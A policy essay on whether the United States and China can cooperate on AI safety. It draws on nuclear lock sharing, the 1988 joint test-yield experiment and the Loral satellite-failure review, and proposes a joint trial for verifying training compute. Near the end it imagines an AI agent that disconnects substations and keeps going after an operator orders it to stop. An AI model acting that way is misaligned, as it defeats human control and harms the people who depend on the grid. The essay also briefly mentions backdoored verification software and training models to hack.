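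Bucknall and colleagues expressly did not investigate the benefits of cooperation, which a government needs to weigh alongside the risks. A common glossary of AI terms would be nearly free of risk but might achieve nothing, while a joint test for biological weapons risk would be more dangerous but might prevent a catastrophe. Bucknall and colleagues do not want governments to avoid cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations altogether.

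The Singapore Consensus goes further, describing shared research priorities as serving everyone "at little to no competitive cost" and citing Bucknall and colleagues in support of cooperation on verification, risk-management standards and certain evaluations. This claim is stronger than the table supports, at least for evaluations. The endorsement is also not fully independent, because two members of the steering committee, Mindermann and Yoshua Bengio, had worked on the earlier paper.

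### When a safety method also makes models better

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary from the American research organisation RAND, is more doubtful about technical work of any kind. It favours talking to Chinese experts, partly because American contacts with Soviet specialists helped when the United States later shared ideas about nuclear locks. But many methods for making AI safer can also make it more useful, and RAND distinguishes several ways this happens.

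Some methods improve both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developer then trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. The model learns to refuse requests for poison recipes if raters prefer refusals, and to write better code if they prefer clear and correct code. Raters could equally reward loyalty to Communist Party ideology. A better way of collecting or using the ratings would improve all of these results, so an American laboratory that shared it could not limit its use to safety.

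Other methods become dangerous only when somebody repurposes them. For example, a developer can use a model's score on ExploitBench, the hacking test run on Kimi K3 in July 2026, to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release. The developer can also have a model attempt the test's tasks thousands of times and train it on the attempts that scored well, which would teach the model to hack.

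Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can help a rival by accident. Researchers look at how a model reaches its answers, hoping to learn whether it is safe. RAND reports that in a few cases interpretability findings inspired designs that need less computing power. Such designs are no safer than the old ones, and they would be especially valuable to Chinese developers, who have trouble getting advanced chips.

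RAND's broader concern is that making a technology safer can encourage people to take more risks with it. Drivers with seatbelts and good brakes may drive faster. Similarly, a Chinese general who considers a model too erratic to use might put it in a weapon once American researchers help make it more reliable, even if it still sometimes fails.

One objection is that Chinese researchers will make most of these discoveries anyway. RAND accepts that this has some merit but answers that even a lead of a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This answer is reasonable for unpublished work but weak for methods that are already public, such as human feedback. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Chinese researchers published their own version of that method, so an American who discussed the basic technique in Shanghai would reveal nothing new.

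RAND would rather have the two countries discuss how to manage risk, where to draw red lines, how to run a safety institute and how to report incidents. It thinks the United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required companies to report incidents in some form. These topics largely match the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues also consider easy.

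The disagreement is about verification. This is technical work, but RAND does not discuss it, and most of RAND's objections would not apply to it. A method for checking how much computing power a developer has used does not train a model, gives no score to train against and reveals little about how to design a model. It could reveal something about chips, and a government that trusted its rival's reports might feel freer to build larger models. But these dangers seem smaller than those of sharing a better training method.

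### Concerns that both countries share

A safe topic is of little use if only one country cares about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared what American and Chinese institutions had written about AI for domestic readers. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Most of the documents came from governments and companies, and they included laws, technical standards and the papers developers publish with new models.

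Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and labelled the relevant passages by risk and by method of governance, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University list. That gave them 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of them then independently graded the overlap in each category and resolved disagreements by discussion. They rated the overlap strong if nearly all the evidence agreed, moderate if there was agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence showed different views.

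| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, officials and experts together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licences or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
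| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Rival states can use similar words for different concerns. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but it classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked whether a model would make building a weapon easier than an internet search would. A Chinese cybersecurity standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of its safety standard and removed the reference from a later one.

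The study includes no measure of how consistently different people applied the labels, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that his successor has since cancelled. The findings describe the spring of 2024, when both governments had different priorities. They may now understate the overlap on dangerous capabilities, since China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also reports that Scott Bessent said in November that Washington expected to exchange best practices with Beijing on testing models before release.

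Some of the topics on which the two countries agree are risky to work on together. Both want reliable AI, but a technique that makes a model more reliable would also make it a better product and perhaps a better weapon. The topics RAND favours are safer, but the countries agree on them less. Comparing ways of managing risk would reveal little, for example, but Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on risk assessments. To reduce the risk of working together on reliability, they suggest drawing up technical standards for commercial products and leaving national security out. The two sides would then agree on how to measure reliability but work separately to achieve it.

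Outside audits look promising because the overlap is moderate and a method that lets an auditor prove its results are accurate falls under verification. American documents treat outside auditors as desirable in themselves, whereas Chinese ones tend to present them as an option for companies that cannot do the work alone. Two universities could still study together how to make an audit trustworthy.

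### A joint trial of claims about computing power

If the United States and China agreed to tell each other before training any model above a certain size, each would need to check the other's reports of how much computing power it had used. Neither government would trust a checking tool from the other, but both might trust a public method that their own researchers had tried hard to cheat.

Yonadav Shavit outlined a method of this kind in a 2023 paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite. While training a model, the developer saves a copy of its weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A checker later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer trained the model for longer than it reported, the two should not match.

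An American and a Chinese university could try this on a small scale. Each would train the same public model, with one billion weights, on the same 20 billion tokens of public text. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for every token, so each run would need 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> calculations. Eight H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would finish in about ten and a half hours. The number of calculations is about 800,000 times smaller than the threshold in China's draft export controls.

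Each team would divide its run into 100 intervals and publish a digital fingerprint of every saved copy, so that it could not alter the copies afterwards. The other team would then choose 20 intervals to repeat, which would take a fifth of the original computing power. If the first team had cheated in ten of the 100 intervals, the second team would have about a 90.5 per cent chance of checking at least one of them.

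Whether it would recognise the interval as false is harder to predict, because the teams use their own hardware. The American team might have Nvidia chips and the Chinese team Huawei ones. Different chips add up long series of numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently, so the results will not match exactly even if both teams are honest. The teams would have to decide how large a difference to accept. A cheat can hide extra training if the limit is too loose, but a limit that is too strict will lead them to accuse honest developers.

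To find the right limit, a third university, perhaps in Singapore, would secretly tell each team which runs to cheat on. All three would then publish how many cheats the method caught and how many honest runs it wrongly rejected. A failure would be worth publishing too, since both governments would then know not to rely on the method in a treaty.

The five terms of a bounded arrangement are fairly easy to set for such a project. The participants would be named researchers at the three universities. Each university would first check its partners for military links and against sanctions lists, as national research guidelines already advise. The researchers would use only the public model, public text, published code and chips they already had. Because the model, text and code would all be public, the project should need no export licence from either government.

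The teams would agree to measure how often the method fails and to exclude work on making training faster. Each team should also deal with faults in its own hardware without help from the other. If the Chinese team's chips gave strange results, the American researchers might be tempted to help repair the chips' software, which would be useful to Huawei.

The Singaporean university would supervise the trial, and the teams would keep all their code in a public archive. Bucknall and colleagues suggest paying outsiders to find flaws in shared verification software, because a partner might insert a backdoor that makes the software approve that partner's false reports. Each university would also have to answer to its own government, which might be more concerned about where researchers were travelling than about the science.

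The project would end after a year. Either side could leave earlier, and the supervisor would suspend the work if anyone asked for unpublished code or details of a chip's design. The one-year limit is useful because relations can change quickly. In July 2026, when Washington threatened sanctions over distillation, analysts told Reuters that the dispute could derail the official talks on AI, according to CTV News. Ending the project would not erase what the teams had already learned, so the partners would have to exclude sensitive material at the start.

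A successful trial would still leave large gaps. A method that works with eight chips may fail with 30,000. The method also checks only the training that a developer reports, so it would miss a second model trained in secret on other chips. Shavit's proposal therefore also involves tracking who owns the chips, and Bucknall and colleagues mention spot checks on shipments.

Sharing the saved copies would be the hardest part. Two universities can freely exchange copies of a small public model, but Anthropic would never send the weights of Mythos to a checker in Beijing. Somebody would have to repeat the intervals inside sealed equipment that reported only whether the results matched. The Singapore Consensus lists hardware of this general kind among its priorities, so that companies and even states can prove they are keeping a promise without revealing their secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think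 the technology is at an early stage. Each side's engineers would also want to take the equipment apart before trusting it, which would bring in the details of chip design that the small trial had left out.

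## Nuclear locks and test measurements shared with the Soviet Union

If an American and a Chinese university checked each other's claims about computing power, they would be following a nuclear precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site, because their governments could not agree on how to check the size of a test. In the 1960s the United States also let the Soviet Union know about a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. China later asked for help with such locks but did not get it.

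### What Washington told Moscow

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a device in a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Guards and fences keep strangers away, but a PAL can also stop the guards themselves from arming the weapon. In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy the devices. His order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), covered "all nuclear weapons now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", for both American and allied forces.

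That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. Soviet officials could learn from such a speech that the Americans thought a coded lock was feasible and worth paying for, and Soviet engineers could then design their own. Soviet officials would not learn from it how the American mechanism worked or how to build a better warhead.

Accounts differ on whether Moscow got more than this. RAND writes that the United States "shared technology" with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. A 2007 New York Times report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007), mentions past American aid to France and Russia on "delicate points of nuclear security", which could refer to the help Russia received after the Soviet collapse. Neither passage mentions the transfer of a design or a device, so Moscow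 probably received only the idea and the reasons for it, and built its own locks.

RAND credits earlier contact between experts with making this possible. *Joint Verification Experiment*, a history page from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says that scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories first worked together in 1988, so weapons designers can hardly have been involved in that earlier contact. Other American and Soviet scientists had met at conferences on civilian nuclear power in Geneva in 1955 and 1958, and through Pugwash, an informal network of scientists concerned about nuclear war. Such meetings were enough to pass on an idea, though probably not to build a device together.

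### China asks for help

China's request for help with permissive action links came through Harold Agnew, who had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1979. Agnew brought the request back from a 1982 visit to China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, which Hecker (2026) describes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Agnew went as a private citizen, and his hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home. The US Department of Energy refused the request, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

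The legal reason looks weak. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but China had tested one in 1964, and the treaty counts any country that did so before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty also forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and a cautious lawyer may have worried that a lock counted as part of a weapon. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. By 1994, Los Alamos suspected that China had got help with the locks from Russia instead.

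RAND attributes the failure with China partly to a lack of earlier contact, which fits poorly with the account of Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. His laboratory had hosted Chinese scientists in 1978 and 1979, before the request. In 1994 Chinese weapons scientists told a visiting Los Alamos delegation that they wanted to work on the safety of the warheads themselves. But the State Department confined the cooperation to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

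Washington had some reason for caution. While Hecker's delegation was visiting China's main weapons laboratory that October, China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur without telling the visitors. The Chinese had said they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer, but according to a Harvard researcher whom Hecker cites, this test helped China develop a new generation of warheads. China did claim a safety improvement in July 1996, when it said a later test had used a type of explosive that is harder to set off by accident.

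The permitted work led to a week-long demonstration of technology for protecting nuclear materials, held in Beijing in June 1998. The programme then collapsed after a congressional inquiry into the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets turned to alleged spying at the weapons laboratories.

Pakistan was a harder case legally, because it first tested a weapon in 1998 and the treaty does not count it as a nuclear-weapon state. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration debated giving Pakistan the locks and decided it could not. The New York Times attributed the decision to legal restrictions, and also reported that Pakistani officials suspected American-made parts might contain a hidden "kill switch". A general description of the locks would have avoided that suspicion, since Pakistan could have built its own.

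### Would safer weapons be kept readier to fire?

American officials also feared that locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, according to RAND. A government that worries about a rogue officer may store its warheads apart from its missiles, but once it has locks, it may feel safe keeping assembled weapons with army units. If a lock makes unauthorised use of an assembled weapon ten times less likely, but the government then keeps twenty times as many weapons assembled, the overall danger of unauthorised use doubles. Locks also do not prevent a government from ordering a launch because of a false warning, and weapons kept ready leave less time to discover the mistake.

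This reasoning holds only if the lack of a lock keeps the weapons in storage. A government that expects a war may send its weapons to the front anyway, and then a lock can only help. Kennedy's order made the weapons already with NATO units safer, but it may also have made officials more comfortable about sending more. RAND reports the fear about Pakistan but gives no evidence that locks ever led a country to raise its readiness.

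A government deciding whether to help a rival therefore has to estimate what the rival would do without the help. The United States would have to make the same estimate about the Chinese general who might put a more reliable AI model into a weapon. If his army would have used the unreliable model anyway, American help makes an accident less likely, but it also gives China a better weapon.

### How to measure a distant explosion

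The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that the accusations resulted from a measuring error. Both men worked for organisations that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they had a stake in one of the two disputed methods.

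In that method, seismic stations record the waves that an explosion sends through the earth. A formula then converts the size of the waves into the yield, which is the energy released:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants worked out from earlier tests. The American constants came from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Waves travel better under the Soviet test sites, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than a Nevada explosion of the same size. The Nevada formula also overestimated an American test in Alaska in 1965, giving 300 kilotons when the yield was 80.

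In 1977 scientific advisers to the US Air Force accepted that the formula needed correcting. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, they chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Legal tests close to the limit could therefore look like violations.

Random error was a separate problem. American officials considered the seismic method accurate to within a factor of two, meaning 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a cheat cannot control whether the error makes a test appear smaller or larger. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured within the legal limit, and a similar chance of being measured above 600 kilotons.

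Combining measurements from different kinds of seismic wave also reduces random error. If each of Z independent measurements is accurate to within a factor of K, together they are accurate to within a factor of K<sup>1/√Z</sup>. For example, combining three measurements that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drilled a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the rate at which it shortened indicated the yield. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb could change the result by about 50 kilotons.

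*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, supported the administration's complaint that remote seismic methods were not accurate enough. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement. Both findings could be right, because nobody had yet properly calibrated the seismic method for the Soviet sites.

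CORRTEX could not detect a secret test, since it needed a hole drilled beforehand. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that opponents of a complete test ban saw this as an advantage, because the longer governments argued about CORRTEX, the easier it was to put off a ban, which would need other methods of verification.

### The experiment of 1988

At their Washington summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to design a joint experiment, according to an American statement of 17 August 1988 held by the Reagan Library (1988). The experiment was limited to two explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Official teams would measure the yield of each and discuss the results. The arrangement required no further visits after the second test.

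The visitors worked close to a nuclear device. A photograph published by CNS shows American and Soviet specialists beside the container at Semipalatinsk before it went down the shaft. The visitors did not have to look inside, because CORRTEX measures the shock wave in the surrounding rock. But the result also depends on where the device sits in the container and what materials surround it, so the host had to disclose some of these details or accept a less accurate measurement. A CORRTEX cable that close to the device can also pick up electrical signals that might reveal something about its design, so the verification rules had to protect against that.

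The Nevada test on 17 August embarrassed the Americans. Their own method gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150, according to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. C. Paul Robinson, the American negotiator, insisted that the test was clearly below the limit. He may well have been right, because 163 is within a factor of 1.3 of 140. But the same allowance for error applied to Soviet tests that measured slightly above the limit.

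On 14 September, the day of the Semipalatinsk test, the US government announced that the experiments had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX" (Reagan Library, 1988). There had hardly been time to analyse the second explosion. The US government then refused to publish the yield of the Soviet test, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister said his side had suggested publishing it. Independent scientists therefore could not use the yield to make their own comparison of the methods.

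The Senate approved the treaty on 25 September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), an American policy group, attributes this to the success of the experiments. The experiments helped to remove the official objection, but Van der Vink and Paine think the real obstacle was that the Reagan and Bush administrations did not want further limits on testing. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, before ratification, so no Soviet test was measured under the new rules.

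### Which AI safety methods are similar

The AI safety measures most like the locks control access to a model without changing the model. A developer could require two senior employees to enter codes before anyone can copy the weights. An army could require an officer's code before an AI system can fire. An American expert could explain either idea in Beijing without revealing how any model works, and Chinese engineers could build their own version. The expert should not describe the American version in detail, because that might help someone break into it.

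Training a model to behave safely is more like making a weapon "one-point safe", which means that an accidental detonation of its explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. Los Alamos suspected in 1994 that Chinese weapons lacked this property and that China relied on careful handling instead. One-point safety depends on the weapon's design, so explaining how to achieve it could reveal more than explaining a lock. Sharing research on interpretability or training with human feedback carries a similar risk, because both can lead to better models.

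The closest AI equivalent of a nuclear test's yield is the amount of computing power used to train a model. An inspector might estimate it from a data centre's electricity use, or by repeating part of the training. The seismic dispute shows why calibration would matter. If Chinese chips used twice as much electricity per calculation as American ones, an inspector who had calibrated the electricity estimate on American chips would conclude that a Chinese developer had used twice as much computing power as it really had. Each country would first have to let the other measure a training run of known size on the host country's chips.

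An agreement would also need to allow for error. The 1974 treaty came with an understanding that one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year were acceptable. The two governments should also promise, before they know the results, to publish them.

Tests of dangerous abilities are much less like measuring a nuclear yield. There is no agreed unit for how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and the result depends on how skilfully the testers question the model, so two honest teams could get different results. Bucknall and colleagues also rate evaluations as riskier to share than verification.

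### How much earlier contact mattered

The American and Soviet weapons laboratories had never worked together before the experiment, yet they carried out the first test eight months after the summit. Having a clear instruction from both governments and only one quantity to measure apparently made up for much of the trust they lacked. Private scientists had also helped by showing that Moscow would accept foreign instruments around its test site in Kazakhstan. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations there.

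The personal contacts were probably more useful afterwards. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. He became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992. When the Soviet collapse left nuclear materials poorly protected, American laboratories could offer help to people some of their staff already knew.

Contacts between American and Chinese scientists could not overcome the US government's objections, but they have lasted through bad periods in official relations. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford University drew on long-standing relationships to work with Chinese experts on preventing nuclear terrorism between 2014 and 2020. In July 2026 specialists from both countries met at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that their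 governments had opened together ten years earlier. By then rivalry had derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped organise the meeting.

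## American satellites launched on Chinese rockets

The congressional inquiry that ended cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the late 1990s began by examining satellite launches. Since 1988 the United States had let Chinese rockets launch American-built satellites, on terms meant to keep Chinese engineers from learning anything useful for missiles. The terms protected the satellites fairly well, but they failed in 1996, when a rocket crashed and American engineers helped the Chinese work out why.

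Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with long-range missiles. In *China*, a Congressional Research Service report, Kan (2003) describes a CIA comparison of the two across 11 categories of technology. Six categories were the same, including engines and propellants, four were similar, including guidance, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

### Sealed crates and American guards

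President Reagan agreed in September 1988 to approve licences for two satellite projects if China first signed an agreement on technology safeguards, among other conditions, according to the White House's *Presidential Decision on access to Chinese Boosters* (1988). In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, an American official called the launches a "carrot" to encourage China to restrain its missile exports.

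The U.S. and Chinese governments signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Satellite Technology Safeguards* on 17 December 1988. It covered the AsiaSat and Aussat satellites, built by the American company Hughes. The Chinese launch company could receive the information it needed to attach a satellite to the rocket and put it into the right orbit, such as the satellite's weight, centre of gravity and electrical connections. Hughes needed written American approval to disclose any other controlled information, and it could not help design, modify or repair the rocket.

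American citizens or permanent residents, trained in security by their government, had to control access to the satellite day and night. It would arrive in sealed crates, which Chinese customs officers agreed not to open. A Chinese driver could take it to the launch pad under American supervision, but only Americans could fuel it and place it in the rocket's nose. The U.S. and Chinese governments also agreed that American officials could inspect the equipment without notice and watch it by closed-circuit television.

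If the United States had clear evidence of a breach, it could suspend or revoke the export licence, and China would have to help return the equipment. After a failed launch, Americans could search for wreckage, and China would hand over any pieces of the satellite without examining or photographing them. But the two governments set out no procedure for investigating why a rocket had failed.

The two governments signed a new safeguards agreement in February 1993. Each satellite still needed an export licence, and the president also had to waive sanctions imposed after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Kan counts 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects by 1998.

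### The crash and the fax

On 15 February 1996, a Long March 3B rocket took off from Xichang in south-west China on its first commercial flight, carrying a satellite that the American company Loral had built for Intelsat, an international satellite cooperative. The rocket tipped over before clearing the launch tower and hit a hillside 22 seconds into the flight, destroying a nearby village. Official Chinese reports said six people died, but other accounts said about 100. These details come from the 1999 report of the Cox Committee, a congressional inquiry, published in the government archive GovInfo.

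Chinese officials kept Loral's staff away from the wreckage for about 12 hours, and Loral never recovered the satellite's encryption devices. The committee thought the explosion had probably destroyed them, and the National Security Agency saw no risk to other satellites.

Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures. In March they refused to insure the next launch, which would carry a Hughes satellite, unless outside experts reviewed the Chinese investigation. China Great Wall, the state company that sold the launches, asked Wah Lim, a senior vice-president at Loral, to lead the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, as well as retired experts. Loral and Hughes both had satellites waiting for Chinese rockets, so they had a commercial reason to settle the matter quickly.

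Loral had State Department licences for the launch, but none for a review of the failure. One licence expressly prohibited any technical assistance that might help China improve its rockets. On 11 April an outside member of Loral's security committee recommended showing any report to the State Department before the Chinese saw it, but nobody was assigned to tell Lim.

The review team first met on 22 April in California. Loral's technology control manager told the members that they had no licence but could ask questions, accept or reject the Chinese conclusions, and discuss public information. He later said there had not been enough time to get a licence. No American official attended that meeting or the second round in Beijing.

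The Chinese investigators blamed the unit that sensed the rocket's direction. They thought a wire in the unit's inner frame had repeatedly lost and regained contact. But their simulation reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. They had also dismissed a flat reading from another part, the follow-up frame, as bad data. The review team asked them to explain the whole flight and suggested the break might be elsewhere.

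Nick Yen, a Loral engineer who was the team's secretary, faxed a draft report to China Great Wall on 7 May and the final version on 10 May. By then Loral's general counsel and its export control manager were trying to stop the report from leaving the company. The manager later said he had told Yen on 10 May not to send it without State Department approval. A Pentagon analyst learned of the report from a trade newspaper a few days later, and the government ordered the companies to stop.

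About ten days after the final report reached Beijing, Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame. They finished about a month later, having traced the failure to faulty joints in the frame's amplifier.

### How much China gained

Given the timing, the American advice probably helped. The Pentagon concluded in 1996 that the review had "very likely" led the Chinese to the true cause. Loral denied that any of the improvements China later announced came from the review.

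The idea of a fault in the follow-up frame came from the Chinese, however, not the review team. By the Cox Committee's own account, China Great Wall had listed an open circuit there as one of four possible causes in March and had ruled it out by mid-April. This is hard to reconcile with a 1998 finding by several American agencies that the team had suggested causes the Chinese apparently had not considered. The Americans mainly persuaded the Chinese to reopen a question they had closed too early. That was still valuable, because a wrong diagnosis would have left the fault in other rockets.

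The benefit to China's missiles is less certain. A Pentagon office concluded in May 1997 that the advice was likely to make them more reliable, especially their guidance. The Cox Committee thought China could adapt the guidance unit for a planned road-mobile missile if it first made the unit more rugged. The agencies that reviewed the case in 1998 considered the unit an unlikely choice for future long-range missiles. They were more worried that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose a failure and could use the same methods on any rocket or missile.

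Others thought the harm was small. The CIA, which looked only at missile proliferation, found in June 1996 that the report had revealed no significant missile technology. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in 1998 that satellite launches had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally", although he thought they had helped China solve one guidance problem sooner. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the long-range missiles China had already deployed. It thought help from other countries had probably mattered more, but concluded that information from some launches would help China improve its missiles.

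China then reported 27 successful space launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. If each launch had a one in ten chance of failing, a run that long would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of happening, so the rockets had probably become more reliable. But China had also made dozens of other changes, and the run included rockets with different guidance systems. The run is therefore weak evidence of how much the Americans contributed, and even weaker evidence about missiles.

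The exchange also benefited the United States. Chinese engineers showed the Americans details of their guidance unit, and a more reliable rocket was less likely to destroy another American satellite or another village. Officials deciding whether to license the review would have had to weigh these benefits against the possible help to Chinese missiles, but nobody applied for a licence, so no official made that judgement beforehand.

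### The inquiry and its consequences

In April 1998 The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 10 in June to set up the Cox Committee, which had five Republican and four Democratic members. They unanimously approved a classified report on 30 December and published a declassified version on 25 May 1999. By then the inquiry had expanded to include computers and nuclear espionage.

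In October 1998, before the report came out, Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective 15 March 1999. According to The Space Review, Commerce had been in charge only since 1996 and had taken over all communications satellites by October of that year.

This transfer would not have prevented the Loral case, because Loral's licences had come from the State Department. It better addressed an earlier case. After a Chinese rocket destroyed a Hughes satellite in January 1995, a single Commerce official, without consulting the State Department or the Pentagon, let Hughes give China its analysis of the failure. Another part of the 1998 law more directly addressed what had gone wrong in 1996, by requiring a licence for any investigation of a launch failure.

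The State Department settled civil charges with three groups of companies. The figures below are from Kan. The Arms Control Association gives the same figures for Lockheed Martin, whose case concerned a Chinese motor used to move satellites into their final orbit.

| Company | Settlement announced | Main subject | Fine | Spending on export compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 14 June 2000 | Assessment of a Chinese motor in 1994 | $8 million | $5 million |
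| Loral | 9 January 2002 | The 1996 review | $14 million | $6 million |
| Hughes and Boeing | 5 March 2003 | The 1995 and 1996 failures and other projects | $20 million | $12 million |

Boeing was included because it had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000. Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges. Boeing and Hughes admitted many of the violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology*. The Justice Department had ended its criminal investigations in January 2002 without prosecuting Loral or Hughes.

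The new licensing rules also affected American satellite makers that had done nothing wrong. In 2001 their trade association claimed that California's satellite industry had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue and more than 1,000 new jobs because of the rules. It also reported that the American share of orders for large communications satellites had fallen from 76 per cent (19 orders) in 1997 to 45 per cent (13 orders) in 2000.

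By those figures, the world market grew slightly, from about 25 orders to 29, so weak demand does not explain the fall. If American companies had kept their 1997 share, they would have won about 22 orders in 2000. But 1997 was their best year, European competitors might have caught up anyway, and the association was lobbying to change the rules. Demand fell after 2000, so later losses are harder to attribute to licensing.

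Launches of American satellites from China stopped as well. The president last issued a waiver in February 1998, and sanctions over Chinese missile exports to Pakistan blocked new satellite exports starting in September 2001. Kan found no commercial launches from China between 2000 and late 2003.

In April 2011 Congress also restricted government research by barring NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorised it. Congress later renewed the restriction, known as the Wolf Amendment after its sponsor, Representative Frank Wolf, and added an exception for projects that NASA certifies as safe. The amendment also reflected concerns about espionage and human rights, so it was not simply a result of the 1996 crash.

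### Help with an AI failure

Suppose a Chinese electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. The agent disconnects several substations and continues after an operator orders it to stop. The developer blames a damaged log file. American engineers reviewing this explanation might point out that it does not account for the agent's first ten minutes of activity. Their feedback could prevent another blackout, but it could also teach the developer how to find faults in any agent, including one built for the army.

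Other electricity companies could protect themselves without the full explanation. If they knew what the agent had done, what permissions it had and how the operator finally stopped it, they could withdraw the same permissions from their own agents that day. An official channel for AI incidents could carry this information with little risk. Helping the developer find the cause is riskier and needs separate terms.

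The first of these should be permission agreed before anything goes wrong. Lim's team met 12 days after China Great Wall approached him, but in 1999 the State Department aimed to decide on satellite licences within 90 working days. A company under such time pressure will be tempted to go ahead without permission. An AI agreement could name the engineers who may review a failure, and an official from each country who can join them within days.

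Only that official should be able to send documents to the other side. Loral's general counsel and export control manager remember differently what steps were taken to stop the report, but the draft had already gone out three days earlier.

The reviewers could also have said less. In early April 1996 Loral had offered not to comment or ask questions during failure reviews for two other launches. The insurers mainly needed to know whether the Chinese explanation was convincing, and the reviewers could have answered yes or no. But even a "no" would have helped the Chinese engineers. Two of the four causes they considered possible were in the inner frame, so rejecting the inner-frame explanation would have left only two.

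Limiting the reviewers to public information would not have been enough. The State Department held that an experienced engineer can provide a controlled service using only published material, because choosing what to point out conveys expertise. This rule is part of arms export law, which does not cover most AI research, but the reasoning also applies to AI. An engineer who tells a developer which of a hundred published tests to run is also sharing the expertise used to choose it.

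According to China's published reply to the Cox Committee, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999), satellite makers give the launch company a reduced mechanical model of the satellite. The company can use it to calculate the stresses of flight, but cannot reconstruct the satellite's real structure from it. AI researchers from rival states could similarly try to reproduce a failure in a small public model and study it there together. This would keep the original model's weights and training data out of the discussion, though some failures may appear only in large models.

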